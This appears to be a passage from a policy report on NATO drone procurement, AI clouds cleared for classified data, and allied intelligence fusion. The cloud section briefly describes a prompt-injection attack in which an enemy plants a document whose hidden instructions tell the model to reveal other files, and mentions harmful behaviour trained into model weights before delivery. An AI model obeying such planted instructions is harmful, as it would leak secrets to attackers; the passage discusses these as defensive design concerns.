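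Drone designs also go out of date quickly. If drones really change every six weeks, the 18-month marketplace contracts will span 13 generations of them, and LEAP's 12-month path to production will span eight or nine. Gisclon writes in *Assessing Ankara* that experts and officials worry NATO takes years to buy technology that is out of date in weeks or months. NATO plans to hold regular new competitions for the marketplace, which should help if allies buy from the later ones.

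Large stockpiles are therefore risky to buy. Software updates can keep some older drones useful, but they can't make a slow interceptor fast enough to catch a jet-powered target. Allies would do better to keep a moderate stock and pay factories to stay ready to expand, with contracts that let engineers change the design between batches. Licensed production needs the same flexibility. Ukraine's permission to build the Octopus will be worth much less to Britain if the factory keeps making the 2026 version after Ukrainian units have switched to another.

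## Computers cleared to run AI on secret data

A drone's recognition software fits on a small onboard computer, but a frontier model needs a data centre. Military staff want to use such models for work like comparing hundreds of intelligence reports. Much of this material is secret, so they can't paste it into a public chatbot. The text would pass through machines that the provider and its contractors control, possibly outside the alliance, and the provider might keep a copy in its logs. Even a question that quotes no documents can reveal military plans. If an officer asks how much weight a particular bridge in Lithuania can carry, anyone who reads the question learns that an army may be planning to cross it.

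### Secrecy levels and accreditation

NATO sorts its secrets into four levels by how much harm a leak would do. From lowest to highest, these are NATO RESTRICTED, NATO CONFIDENTIAL, NATO SECRET and COSMIC TOP SECRET. A leak of RESTRICTED information would be detrimental to the alliance's interests, while a leak of SECRET information would cause grave damage. Anyone who handles the upper three levels needs a clearance, meaning their own government has checked their background and vouches for them. People need only a good reason to see RESTRICTED documents.

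A computer system needs accreditation, a formal decision that it may handle information of a given secrecy level. Accreditation covers the building, staff and network as well as the chips and software. The owner documents the protections, testers try to defeat them, and the owner fixes the problems they find. A security authority then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, usually for a limited period. A major change to the system can reopen the decision.

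In June 2026 NATO Allied Command Transformation, the command in Norfolk, Virginia, that develops the alliance's future capabilities, invited bids for a prototype cloud that could hold information classified up to NATO SECRET. The tender, *Secure Cloud Service* (2026), describes in unusual detail how the system should work.

### One question, step by step

A logistics officer at a NATO headquarters might want to know which Baltic ports could unload tanks next week. Under the tender's rules, the officer logs in with a smart card or a physical security key. The laptop displays a desktop that runs in the data centre and stores no classified files, so a thief who took the laptop would learn little. The system checks the officer's duties as well as the clearance, because a NATO SECRET clearance doesn't entitle anyone to read every NATO SECRET document.

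An officer's question travels over an encrypted private line to an "air-gapped" data centre, one physically separated from the internet. There, software searches a store of approved documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Each document carries a machine-readable marking with its secrecy level and, where needed, the countries allowed to see it. Before the model reads anything, the software should remove any passage the officer is not allowed to see. Otherwise the model could paraphrase a forbidden passage in words that no later filter would recognise.

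The model cites its sources in its answer so that the officer can check it. An enemy might have planted a document containing hidden instructions, such as an order to reveal other files. The tender includes a request for a filter against this kind of attack, called prompt injection. Such filters miss some attacks. Strict permissions are the better protection, because a model can't reveal a document it can't open.

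The answer then needs its own marking. A cautious rule is to give it the highest level of any passage the model read, and to release it only to countries that may see all of them:

level = max(l1, l2, ..., ln), countries = C1 ∩ C2 ∩ ... ∩ Cn,

where l is the level of each passage and C is the set of countries that may see it. If a port survey is NATO RESTRICTED for all 32 allies and a minefield report is NATO SECRET for Norway, Britain and the United States, the answer is NATO SECRET for those three. This rule is safe but makes sharing harder. If a partner may see 90 per cent of documents, and the restrictions fall at random, it may see only 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35 per cent, of answers that draw on ten documents. The officer could ask again and leave out the most restricted source.

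Sometimes the rule is not cautious enough, because facts that are harmless separately can reveal a plan when combined. For this reason, Allied Command Transformation may require administrators to hold a COSMIC TOP SECRET clearance if their system contains a large amount of information, even when none of it is classified above NATO SECRET. Software can't reliably judge when a combination has become more sensitive than its parts, so a person should check important answers before they leave the system.

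An answer sent to a colleague on Poland's national network passes through a controlled gateway. The gateway's guard checks the marking, the file format and any hidden content, and blocks anything the recipient isn't allowed to receive. The gateway also has a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. It can be an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. Diodes are well suited to bringing documents and updates into a secret network, since no data can leak back through them. The security of outgoing answers depends on the guard's software checking each one correctly.

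### Encrypting data during processing

Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored or sent, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Anyone who controls the machine can then copy the data from memory. An air gap deals with this by keeping outsiders away from the machine. Allied Command Transformation wants to compare air gaps with confidential computing, in which the processor reserves a protected area of memory, called an enclave, and decrypts data only there.

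In the proposed design, NATO keeps the master keys in a hardware device at the Norfolk headquarters, and encrypted data goes to an enclave in a commercial data centre. The enclave sends the device a cryptographic proof of its identity and, if the proof is valid, receives a temporary key. The processor decrypts the data inside the enclave, runs the program and encrypts the result before it leaves. The cloud company never holds the master keys, so an intruder who took over its other systems should still find only encrypted data.

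NATO would still have to trust the chip to be secure. In 2025 academic researchers showed they could extract keys from processors of this kind with equipment costing less than $1,000, using an attack they named TEE.fail. They needed physical access to the server, so guards and locked doors are important even for encrypted systems. The design also depends on the link to Norfolk. If an enemy cut it, the enclaves could not get new keys and work would soon stop, even if the data centres were still running.

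### Alliance-owned, linked and commercial designs

Allies can pool classified computing on a site that the alliance owns, on national sites that they link together, or in a commercial cloud.

| Arrangement | Who runs the machines | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alliance-owned site | NATO, or a contractor under its control | One set of rules and one accreditation | One attack or power failure can stop everything |
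| Linked national sites | Each country | Countries keep their secrets at home, and the network can survive the loss of a site | Systems, markings and laws have to match |
| Commercial cloud cleared for allied use | The supplier | Large capacity, available quickly | Allies depend on the supplier and its staff |

Linking national sites is politically attractive but faces legal obstacles. RUSI's *Cloud Capabilities and Obstacles to Adoption for NATO* notes that some laws require data to stay in a particular place even if it is encrypted. A country with such a law can't send its data to idle chips in a neighbouring country. Allies could instead send a question to each country, have a model there read that country's documents, and collect only the answers its government releases. But because no model would read reports from more than one country, the allies could miss connections between them.

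Using commercial clouds avoids years of construction, but most of the large suppliers are American. Chatham House's *For NATO's collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) estimates that a fully European alternative would take years, perhaps decades. A later section discusses the political implications of dependence on American suppliers.

NATO's own plans mix these arrangements. The air-gapped version of the prototype would use contractor-run machines at at least four sites in three NATO countries. This seems a sensible compromise for an experiment, because it is more resilient than a single site and simpler to manage than 32 national ones.

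### What NATO has so far

In September 2026 Amazon Web Services became the first cloud company approved to handle classified information for every NATO member. The approval covers NATO RESTRICTED, the lowest of the four classification levels, although *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval* (Kelly, 2026) describes the data as highly sensitive. War plans and most intelligence are classified well above that level.

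The approval is still a good example of pooling. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre assessed Amazon's services against a NATO security directive, D32, and NATO then made the results available to all allies (Stanciuc, 2026, *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work*). Other governments can rely on Spain's assessment instead of repeating it, and build systems in any of the 15 Amazon regions (groups of data centres) in NATO countries. But the approval covers only Amazon's part, so each customer still has to get its own system accredited by its government or by NCIA. A badly configured system can leak data even on an approved cloud. Any flaw that Spain overlooked would affect all the allies that relied on its assessment.

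NCIA has a quite different arrangement with Google Cloud, which announced a contract in November 2025 to supply an air-gapped cloud for NATO's training and analysis centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland. Google's software will run on separate machines rather than in its ordinary data centres. Briefly's *NATO taps Google for air-gapped sovereign cloud* quotes the company's description of a "significant, multimillion-dollar contract" that gives NATO control over where its data stays and how the cloud operates. Google also promises the highest degree of security, but a supplier's promise is weaker evidence than an accreditation.

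NATO's everyday office work has moved to the cloud faster. NCIA counts more than 11,000 users of its NATO Public Cloud, and it had moved 17 of 20 planned applications there by the time of its 2025 annual report. When it moved one command to the cloud, it launched the service at 80 per cent usability and improved it afterwards, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation. This approach is riskier at the secret level, where an unfinished feature may be the one that keeps an intruder out. NCIA also plans a marketplace of commercial cloud suppliers, initially for its Protected Business Network. NCIA's *Commercial Cloud Service Provider Marketplace* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the planned date for awarding the contract.

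The NATO SECRET prototype is much smaller, with about 100 users, half on the air-gapped design and half on the encrypted commercial one. NATO Allied Command Transformation kept both designs when it amended the tender in July. The prototype would provide secure email and documents, a generative AI service, and space for two specialist groups, one working on the network that will replace the AWACS radar aircraft and the other on maritime surveillance. The command won't accept bids written with generative AI.

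The command expected to sign contracts on 4 September 2026, subject to funding, with a security audit within six months, by early March 2027. A contractor that does the agreed work meets its contract even if the prototype fails the audit. This is reasonable because the main purpose is to find out what accreditation would take. But it means NATO could complete the project successfully and still not have a cloud it is allowed to use for secrets.

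The transatlantic warfighting cloud that leaders announced at Ankara is a much larger idea. NATO's digital strategy, released in January 2026, is probably the closest thing to a published design. It calls for a federated cloud, which links systems with different owners. This cloud would cover several secrecy levels and extend to computers close to the fighting. A separate "warfighting information domain" would combine data from sensors and pass it to weapons. The strategy runs to 2035, so allies are unlikely to have the whole system soon.

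Countries don't have to follow the strategy's technical rules in peacetime. The rules become mandatory when a country joins a shared network for a NATO-led operation, and it may find only then that its systems are incompatible. Exercises reduce this risk. In April 2026 about 700 people from 34 NATO bodies spent three weeks checking that their communications systems worked together, according to NCIA (2026). The testing took place at 35 locations in 14 countries, so more than half the allies hosted none of it.

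Some members are well ahead of the alliance, according to a commander in Romania's defence staff cited in Hill (2026), *Nato struggle to keep up with allies' cloud adoption*. Germany's military IT company ordered an air-gapped Google cloud in May 2025, about six months before NATO's own deal. The Pentagon's generative AI service had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. That is 17,000 times as many as NATO's secret prototype would have, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because the Pentagon launched its service for unclassified work.

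The United States has also had difficulty using AI for secret work. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (November 2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet found "little ability to use the most powerful AI models" for many important defence needs. They mainly blamed a lack of computing infrastructure and slow procurement. They were writing from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which would benefit from more infrastructure and faster procurement, and the situation has probably improved since. But if the richest ally was short of suitable computers a year ago, most of the others probably still are.

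The faster members may also make the common system harder to build. CEPA, an American think tank, warns that allies are hiring national companies for their own clouds while the systems they share need strengthening. *Why NATO Needs a Federated EW Cloud Architecture*, a paper from the NATO-accredited air power centre JAPCC, recommends standard interfaces between national clouds, at least for data on enemy radar and radio signals. These interfaces would let countries go ahead at their own speed without cutting themselves off from their allies.

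### How much computing NATO would need

NATO's cyberdefence work gives the best public indication of its demand for AI. OpenAI reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month through its Communications and Information Agency (NCIA). A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. The monthly figure can be used to estimate how many chips NATO would need to do the same work on its own isolated machines.

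A 30-day month has 2,592,000 seconds, so 300 billion tokens a month is about 116,000 tokens a second. Data centres run large models on accelerators, chips built for this kind of calculation. If each one handles 2,000 tokens a second, NATO needs

116,000 ÷ 2,000 = 58 accelerators.

These would fit in eight ordinary AI servers. The 2,000 is an assumption, and the real speed depends heavily on the model and the chip. Several other factors could make the total much larger or smaller.

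The biggest uncertainty is how much of the input is repeated. An AI agent works in steps, and at each step the software usually sends the model everything that has happened so far. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the total input is 2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 50), or 2.55 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. The computer can skip most of the repeated work by keeping its earlier calculations in a memory cache. OpenAI's figure is for "raw" tokens, which probably includes the repeats. If 90 per cent of those tokens were cached input that needed almost no computation, six accelerators might be enough.

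Demand is also uneven. If NATO's staff did all this work in ten hours a day on 22 working days a month, they would use about 379,000 tokens a second during those hours and need 190 accelerators. An attack on several allies at once could raise demand further, at a time when delays would do the most harm.

Backup also requires spare capacity. For n equal sites to carry the full load when any one of them fails, their total capacity has to be n ÷ (n − 1) times the load. Linking more sites therefore reduces the spare capacity needed, from 100% of the load with two sites to a third with four.

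| Assumption | Tokens per second | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Even load all month | 116,000 | 58 |
| Even load, 90 per cent cached input | 12,000 | 6 |
| Even load, accelerators ten times slower | 116,000 | 579 |
| All work in 220 office hours | 379,000 | 190 |
| Office hours, two sites, either able to fail | 379,000 | 380 |
| Office hours, four sites, any one able to fail | 379,000 | 256 |

At an assumed $40,000 each, 256 accelerators would cost about $10 million, excluding buildings, power and staff. NATO can easily afford that, so accreditation and access to the models look like bigger obstacles than the price of chips. But the estimate covers only cyberdefence at NATO's core institutions in their busiest month. If each of the 32 allies also used that much, they and NATO would need about 1,900 accelerators in total, assuming an even load.

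People asking questions use far less computing power than agents do. Five accelerators could handle the prototype's 100 users if each sent one question a minute and the documents and answer for each question totalled 5,500 tokens. NCIA is still learning how its use will develop. Its general manager, Dylan Browne, said the agency would "build a deeper understanding of token consumption" as it expands, according to Fox and Lion.

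### Running a model and training one

These figures are for running a finished model, and training one takes vastly more computing. A common approximation is that training takes 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Running the model takes about 2 × N × T, where T is the number of tokens it processes. The ratio is therefore 3 × D ÷ T, whatever the size of the model. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, it is

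3 × 20 trillion ÷ 300 billion = 200.

Training that model would take as much computing as NATO would use in 200 months, or nearly 17 years, at its peak rate. Training also requires thousands of accelerators working closely together, normally in one place, whereas separate servers in different countries can each run a model and process queries independently. Allies can therefore run models across linked sites, but training a frontier model that way would make little sense.

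Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with extra examples, is much cheaper, and the tender asks for it. But a model may memorise what it is trained on. If NATO fine-tuned a model on secret reports, the new weights would be secret too, and NATO couldn't remove a report from them each time a less-cleared user asked a question. Retrieval keeps the documents outside the model, where software can check the user's permissions each time. Fine-tuning is safer for teaching a model NATO's terminology and report formats than for teaching it facts.

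### Protecting the weights from thieves and insiders

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the supplier's safeguards, or test it in private to find inputs that make it produce wrong outputs. Some large open models have a trillion weights, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. The tender specifies lines between the headquarters and the data centres that carry 10 gigabits a second, so an intruder could send a model that size over one of them in about 13 minutes.

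One defence is to limit how fast the model's servers can send data out. At one megabit a second, copying the weights would take about 93 days, which gives the monitoring team plenty of time to notice. The servers could still send about 30,000 tokens of text a second, more than enough for the prototype's users. Video calls need far more, so they would need a separate channel. A speed limit would not stop an employee from leaving with the model on a portable drive.

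An AI company has good reason to worry about putting its most valuable product on other people's machines in three countries, and NATO has good reason to keep the company's engineers away from its secrets. Confidential computing can help with both problems, because an enclave can hide the model's weights from the people who run the site and the documents from the supplier. NATO also has to make sure that nobody alters the weights. It can detect any change after delivery by comparing a digital fingerprint of the file with the supplier's, but this won't detect harmful behaviour that someone trained into the model earlier.

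Insiders are a danger to the documents too. In 2023 investigators found that Jack Teixeira, a junior US airman who maintained computer networks, had posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects in an online chat group. He had to find and read them himself, but an insider with a good AI system could ask one question and get a summary of everything relevant. But the tender requires a log of every question and answer with the user's identity, so someone who suddenly asked about subjects unrelated to their work would stand out. This works only if administrators can't edit the logs of their own activity. It would be sensible to give the logs to a separate team and to require two people to approve any export of weights or keys.

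### Keeping an isolated model up to date

A public AI service can switch to a new model overnight. On an isolated network, staff must bring the new weights in through a gateway, scan them and test them, and may need to seek accreditation again. If suppliers release a better model every two months and approval takes six, the secret network stays about three models behind. The OpenAI models that took over the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network were only months newer than the one that failed to do so. An attacker with the newer models could therefore have a large advantage over a defender on an isolated network.

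NATO's chip approvals also seem to lag years behind the market. For engineering simulations, the tender lists two Nvidia accelerators as currently approved by NATO, the A30, introduced in 2021, and the A40, introduced in 2020. The A40 has 48 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 21 of them just to hold a 1,000-gigabyte model, compared with four recent chips with 288 gigabytes each. Suppliers might get newer chips approved for the generative AI service.

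The tender asks for a platform that can host models from different suppliers. This could shorten the delay if authorities accredited the platform once and then ran a shorter set of tests on each new model. Some delay is useful because a fixed model is easier to test, and its supplier can't suddenly change or withdraw it. Security patches for the software around the model are more urgent, so NATO should probably have a faster route for approving them than for approving models.

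### How many sites to use

A data centre that holds a large share of an alliance's secrets and AI capacity is an obvious target for missiles, sabotage and spies. Copying everything to more sites protects against destruction but gives spies more places to try. If each of n sites independently has a chance p of being destroyed in a war and a chance q of leaking, the chance of losing every copy is pⁿ and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

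If each site has a 10 per cent chance of being lost and a 2 per cent chance of a leak, four sites have only a 0.01 per cent chance of all being lost, but nearly an 8 per cent chance of at least one leak. In practice the sites would not be fully independent, since one flaw in their shared software could expose all of them at once.

Encryption makes this trade-off easier, because a spy who steals encrypted files without the keys gets nothing useful. Allies can then keep many copies of the data and closely guard a few sets of keys. They need more than one set, because losing the only one would make the data permanently unreadable. They can also leave the most sensitive material out of the common store, though the model's answers would then be less complete.

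A week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's parliament changed the law so that government data could leave the country. An early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre. Cloud storage protected essential government and military data as Russia destroyed infrastructure, according to Calcara's *NATO's Digital Modernisation*. Allies whose laws still require military data to stay on their own territory could change them in peacetime and agree in advance which neighbours would hold copies of it.

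## Shared intelligence collection: from many sensors to one picture

Much of the secret material in an allied data centre starts as a radar echo, a satellite photograph or an intercepted phone call collected by one country's sensors. People and software have to turn this into something a commander can use, and the country that collected it has to agree to share it.

### From a question to a decision

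Armed forces call this process the intelligence cycle. Suppose NATO's top commander wants to know whether a Russian tank regiment has left its barracks near Estonia. In the tasking step, staff turn the question into instructions for particular sensors. NATO's military headquarters, SHAPE, can order the alliance's own surveillance drones to look (NATO, 2025), but it can only ask governments to use theirs.

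To collect intelligence, a drone flies along the allied side of the border, up to 18 kilometres high, and points its radar across the border. The radar combines echoes from many points on the flight path to produce images as sharp as those from a much larger antenna. It works at night and through cloud.

A detection model then marks possible vehicles in the images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the American system draws a yellow box around each possible target in live satellite or drone video. Without such software, most images would go unexamined. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images Maxar's satellites collect in a day.

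In the fusion step, software compares the detections with other reports to work out which ones describe the same thing. If the drone detects 30 vehicles at a crossroads, and a satellite photographs 30 vehicles ten kilometres away twenty minutes later, they could be one column driving at 30 kilometres an hour or two separate columns. If the software gets this wrong, it will report either twice as many vehicles as there are or half as many.

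An analyst then reviews the images behind the labels and considers other explanations, such as a routine exercise. Finally, a disclosure officer decides which allies may see the report. CSIS calls this step "notoriously slow and bureaucratic". The American system now includes a language model that helps officers look up the disclosure rules.

### What allies resist sharing, and why

Allies can pool the sensors, the raw data or the finished reports, and they have different reasons for holding back each one.

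A jointly owned sensor is expensive, and it can't be in two places at once. In a crisis, Norway might want a drone over the Barents Sea while Romania wants it over the Black Sea. A country with its own drone can decide where to send it without negotiating with allies.

Raw data is the most useful form of intelligence for an ally to receive, because the ally can check it and look for things the owner missed, but it also reveals how good the sensor is. In August 2019 President Trump posted a very sharp photograph of a failed Iranian rocket launch, and amateur satellite watchers soon worked out which secret American satellite had taken it. A recording of a phone call is more sensitive still, because if it leaks, the enemy learns which line is tapped and can stop using it.

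Governments share finished reports most readily because the writer can leave out the source. But the recipient then has to take the report on trust. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, German intelligence passed on to the United States an Iraqi defector's claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories. American intelligence officers could not question the defector, code-named Curveball, until a year after the invasion. His claims were false, and they had become part of the American case for war.

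Governments that share intelligence usually keep originator control, the rule that the country of origin decides who else may receive it. If Germany uses one sentence from a British report in its own, it needs British consent before sending its report to Poland. Without the rule, governments would share much less, because any recipient could pass their secrets on. But the rule slows fusion. If a report draws on five countries, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of consenting within a day, the chance that all five consent by then is 33 per cent. Allies can shorten the wait by agreeing in advance on what may go to whom, for example that all positions of Russian air defences may go to all 32 NATO members.

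### NATO's own drones and aircraft

A sensor that the alliance owns avoids much of this difficulty, because no single government is the originator. This was a major argument for NATO's ground surveillance drones. When defence ministers agreed in 1995 to pursue a jointly owned system, the aim, in NATO's words, was "rapid unrestricted and unfiltered access" to the data.

The allies took 26 years to get a shared surveillance system. They considered and dropped several designs, including a mixed fleet of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that was too expensive for European budgets. Fifteen countries ordered an American drone, the RQ-4D Phoenix, in 2012, and the system reached its initial capability in February 2021. Five of the drones now fly from Sigonella in Sicily. The fifteen countries paid for the system, and all the allies share the running costs. Britain and France offer their own surveillance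 aircraft in place of some of the money.

The NATO Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Force (NISRF), which flies them, also analyses data that governments send it. In a 2026 deployment to Norway and Finland, its drones flew about 180 hours and its specialists produced more than 500 intelligence products (NISRF, 2026). Those flight hours equal roughly a week of continuous watching by one aircraft, spread over several weeks. The number of products measures effort, and it would be more useful to know how many of them changed a commander's mind.

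Two larger purchases are planned, but both are less firm than the announcements at Ankara suggested. NATO (2026) announced that Denmark, Finland, Germany and Norway were procuring up to five MQ-4C Tritons, drones that can watch the sea for 24 hours at a time. The four countries had signed only a letter of intent, according to Seapower's *NATO Signals Intent to Expand Maritime ISR Capability* (2026). Joint Forces News' *NATO Selects Saab GlobalEye* (2026) reports that Saab had not signed a contract for the ten GlobalEye radar aircraft when NATO announced them. Saab's chief executive valued that deal at up to $4.5 billion, with deliveries from 2030 if the parties signed soon, according to a Reuters report on Euronext.

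A small country can also pool GlobalEye aircraft without joining a fleet of ten. In September the Netherlands signed a letter of intent for one, which it will pool with Sweden's three. Großwald's *Netherlands Signs Intent for One Saab GlobalEye, Pooled With Sweden's Three* (2026) gives 2031 as the delivery date, but the Dutch get access to the Swedish aircraft from 2028. A single aircraft is a poor investment because it spends much of its life in maintenance. If each aircraft is independently ready to fly half the time, a pool of four has at least one ready 94 per cent of the time.

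### Satellites that stay national

NATO mostly pools satellite data. Its Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space (APSS) programme runs Aquila, a "virtual constellation" that combines images from members' satellites and commercial companies. The programme reached initial operational capability on 4 December 2025 with 18 allies, three years after Luxembourg provided the first funding, according to NCIA's *The Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space (APSS) programme reaches Initial Operational Capability* (2025). Spain became the 19th in July 2026. Breaking Defense's *Eight NATO allies to create new satellite mega constellation* (2026) reports that members have also promised to pay jointly for commercial images.

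Three years is quick compared with 26 for the drones. The satellites already existed, and no government had to give up control of its own. But governments can still hold back their best images, so the programme is probably most useful where commercial satellites are good enough, such as for counting ships in a harbour. Eight allies are also exploring a shared network of new satellites, called HALO, for communications, intelligence and missile tracking.

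### The Maven Smart System

To combine all this data, NATO bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. NATO finalised the contract on 25 March 2025, according to DefenseScoop. Janes reported that the purchase took six months, making it one of the quickest in NATO's history, and that nine member countries were already using the software. NATO did not formally test it alongside other systems at that year's main interoperability exercise, which an official attributed to technical reasons.

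Maven takes data from existing command systems and shows it on one map. This requires a shared vocabulary. If one country's database lists a "jet" and another's an "air platform", software can't combine the entries until someone has defined how the terms relate. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, explains in NCIA's magazine NITECH that Maven provides these definitions for all the systems connected to it. It also records where each piece of data came from and who changed it. An analyst can use this record to check whether two matching reports come from separate sources. But if an ally removed the source before sharing its report, the analyst can't trace the report back any further than that ally.

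In the American version, a user can also select a detected target, compare the weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. David told a conference in Brussels that NATO was moving to connect "a multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. A later section discusses who may approve such an attack.

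David's team of eight connected 15 systems in under a year, and users had built just under 50 applications. On 22 June 2026 Maven reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO's security board has also cleared it for the alliance's classified network. By the end of November everyone in Allied Command Operations, which is responsible for NATO's military operations, could use it, though not everyone does. In Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, David says generals and admirals support the system but many officers of his own rank would rather stick with PowerPoint.

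These milestones show that the software runs and that people are allowed to use it. NATO's announcement gives no figures on whether its staff now find targets faster or make fewer mistakes. The best figures come from American forces. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, though two decades of other improvements in computers and sensors must account for some of that gain. In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before. Neither figure shows how many of the targets were the right ones. An American corps also works mostly with American data, so it doesn't have to wait for 31 other governments.

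### Whether fusion is the bottleneck

*Fusion on paper or in practice?* (Zuber and Herr, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council, argues that NATO has enough sensors but is weak at combining what they collect. The alliance has no central intelligence agency. It relies on 32 national intelligence cycles, and each government decides what to share, when and with whom. NATO has had an Intelligence Fusion Centre for years, but national restrictions and uneven trust limit what it receives. Zuber and Herr count at least thirteen days with airspace incursions on the eastern flank in the last months of 2025, and see the response as evidence that NATO could not combine information quickly.

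Their most striking evidence comes from Ukraine, where Delta, a system that combines satellite, radar and drone data, cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it from about 72 hours to about two minutes. They attribute this to combining the data rather than to the quality of any one sensor.

The comparison needs some care. The figures come from a Ukrainian deputy defence minister, who also said that short-range systems near the front respond fastest, so two minutes is closer to the best case than to the average. Ukraine also acquired a huge number of drones in the same years, and a drone already overhead shortens the wait whatever software its operators use. Most importantly, Ukraine is one country with one command and doesn't need anyone's consent to use its own pictures. Zuber and Herr recognise this and advise NATO against copying Ukraine's model wholesale.

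Amazon Web Services, one of NATO's cloud suppliers, supported the study, which recommends spending more on cloud computing. The Atlantic Council says its donors don't control its conclusions. The study's diagnosis matches the experience of Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, though he is hardly neutral either. He told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

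The claim that NATO has enough sensors is more doubtful. It may be true of the 32 allies together, but ICDS lists drones like Triton and aircraft like GlobalEye among the capabilities for which Europe still depends too heavily on the United States. The United States can also stop sharing intelligence, as it briefly did with Ukraine in 2025. And radar built to find jets often misses small, low-flying drones, which leaves no data to combine. Combining data seems to be the bigger constraint for satellites and high-flying aircraft, but for cheap drones near the ground it seems to be detection.

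Zuber and Herr want NATO to require common data standards for all new cloud services by 2029, and to have its core cloud working in 2027. This would remove technical delays but not the wait for consent to release a report. Suppose tasking takes 6 hours, the flight 4, analysis 8 and release 12, or 30 hours in all. Software that made the analysis ten times faster would save 7.2 hours, but the report would still take almost 23. An agreement that halved the release time would save 6 hours without any new technology.

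### What combining sensors gains

Fusion also involves a choice between missing targets and raising false alarms. Suppose three allies' sensors each detect 40 per cent of the targets they look at, and each wrongly reports a target in 5 per cent of empty places. If their errors are independent and any one report is enough to raise an alarm, the three together detect

1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 78 per cent of targets,

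which is almost twice what one sensor detects. But they also raise a false alarm in

1 − (1 − 0.05)³ = 14 per cent of empty places.

Most places contain no target, so false alarms outnumber real ones, as they do on computer networks. The table shows the results of applying different rules to 10,000 map squares, 100 of which contain a tank.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Tanks found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
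|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 40 | 495 | 7% |
| Any of the three | 78 | 1,412 | 5% |
| At least two of the three | 35 | 72 | 33% |
| All three | 6 | 1 | 84% |

The best rule depends on what the alarm triggers. "Any of the three" is sensible if an alarm only sends a drone for a closer look. Even two matching reports would be far too weak a basis for a decision to fire, since two in three of those alarms would be false. Good fusion software therefore records how many reports match and passes on a probability instead of a yes or no.

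### When every sensor relies on the same model

The calculation assumes that the sensors make mistakes independently. If all three allies run the same detection model on similar images, they will tend to miss the same tanks and mistake the same barns for tanks. If the three sensors always agreed, they would find 40 per cent of tanks and raise false alarms in 5 per cent of empty squares whichever rule the allies chose, so the second and third sensors would add nothing.

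The greater danger is overconfidence. An analyst who sees three matching alarms and assumes they are independent will put the chance of a tank at 84 per cent. If the sensors all make the same errors, the chance is 7 per cent.

Even a little copying removes most of the reliability gained by using three sensors. Suppose the three sensors behave as one in a tenth of the squares and independently in the rest. All three then report about 10 of the 100 tanks, but also about 51 of the 9,900 empty squares, and the chance that a triple alarm is real falls from 84 to 16 per cent. Nearly all the false triple alarms come from the squares where the sensors behave as one, because independent errors rarely coincide.

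Allies should therefore test their systems on places where they already know what is there, and measure how often the systems fail together as well as how often each one fails. Using different models helps, and Maven can run models from several companies, including France's Mistral AI and America's Meta, but these may have learned from similar pictures. Combining different kinds of sensor is probably more reliable, since a barn that looks like a tank in a photograph is unlikely to give off the same heat as a tank.

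### Decoys and too much trust

An enemy can cause shared errors on purpose. A decoy that fools one ally's model will fool every ally that uses the same model. Zuber and Herr warn that commercial and open-source data is especially easy to manipulate. In June 2021, faked signals made public ship-tracking data show a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while harbour webcams showed both still in Odesa. In this case, fusing the two sources exposed the deception, because whoever faked the signals had not also faked the webcam footage.

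People assigned to catch software's mistakes often defer to it instead, a tendency called automation bias. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide. Pooling intelligence can make this bias worse, because an analyst who receives only the label "tank, 90 per cent" from an ally has no image to check it against.

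Too many false alarms have the opposite effect, since someone who has correctly dismissed nineteen alarms will be inclined to dismiss the twentieth. Headquarters can test for both problems by slipping in images whose contents they already know, and by asking analysts for their judgement before showing them the model's. Commanders may be unwilling to spare the time this takes. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though many teams share the work and staff prepare many targets long before a war.

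### Data about citizens

Radar images of tanks raise few privacy concerns, unlike phone records, intercepted messages and drone video of towns. NISRF also supports border control and counter-terrorism, where many of the people observed are civilians.

EU data protection law largely leaves national security to the member states, but courts have set limits on intelligence sharing. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's basic rights protect foreigners abroad from surveillance by German intelligence, and that passing their data to foreign services requires safeguards. A year later the European Court of Human Rights found fault with Swedish law partly because it did not require officials to consider people's privacy before sending intelligence to foreign partners. The European court has jurisdiction over most NATO members, but not the United States or Canada.

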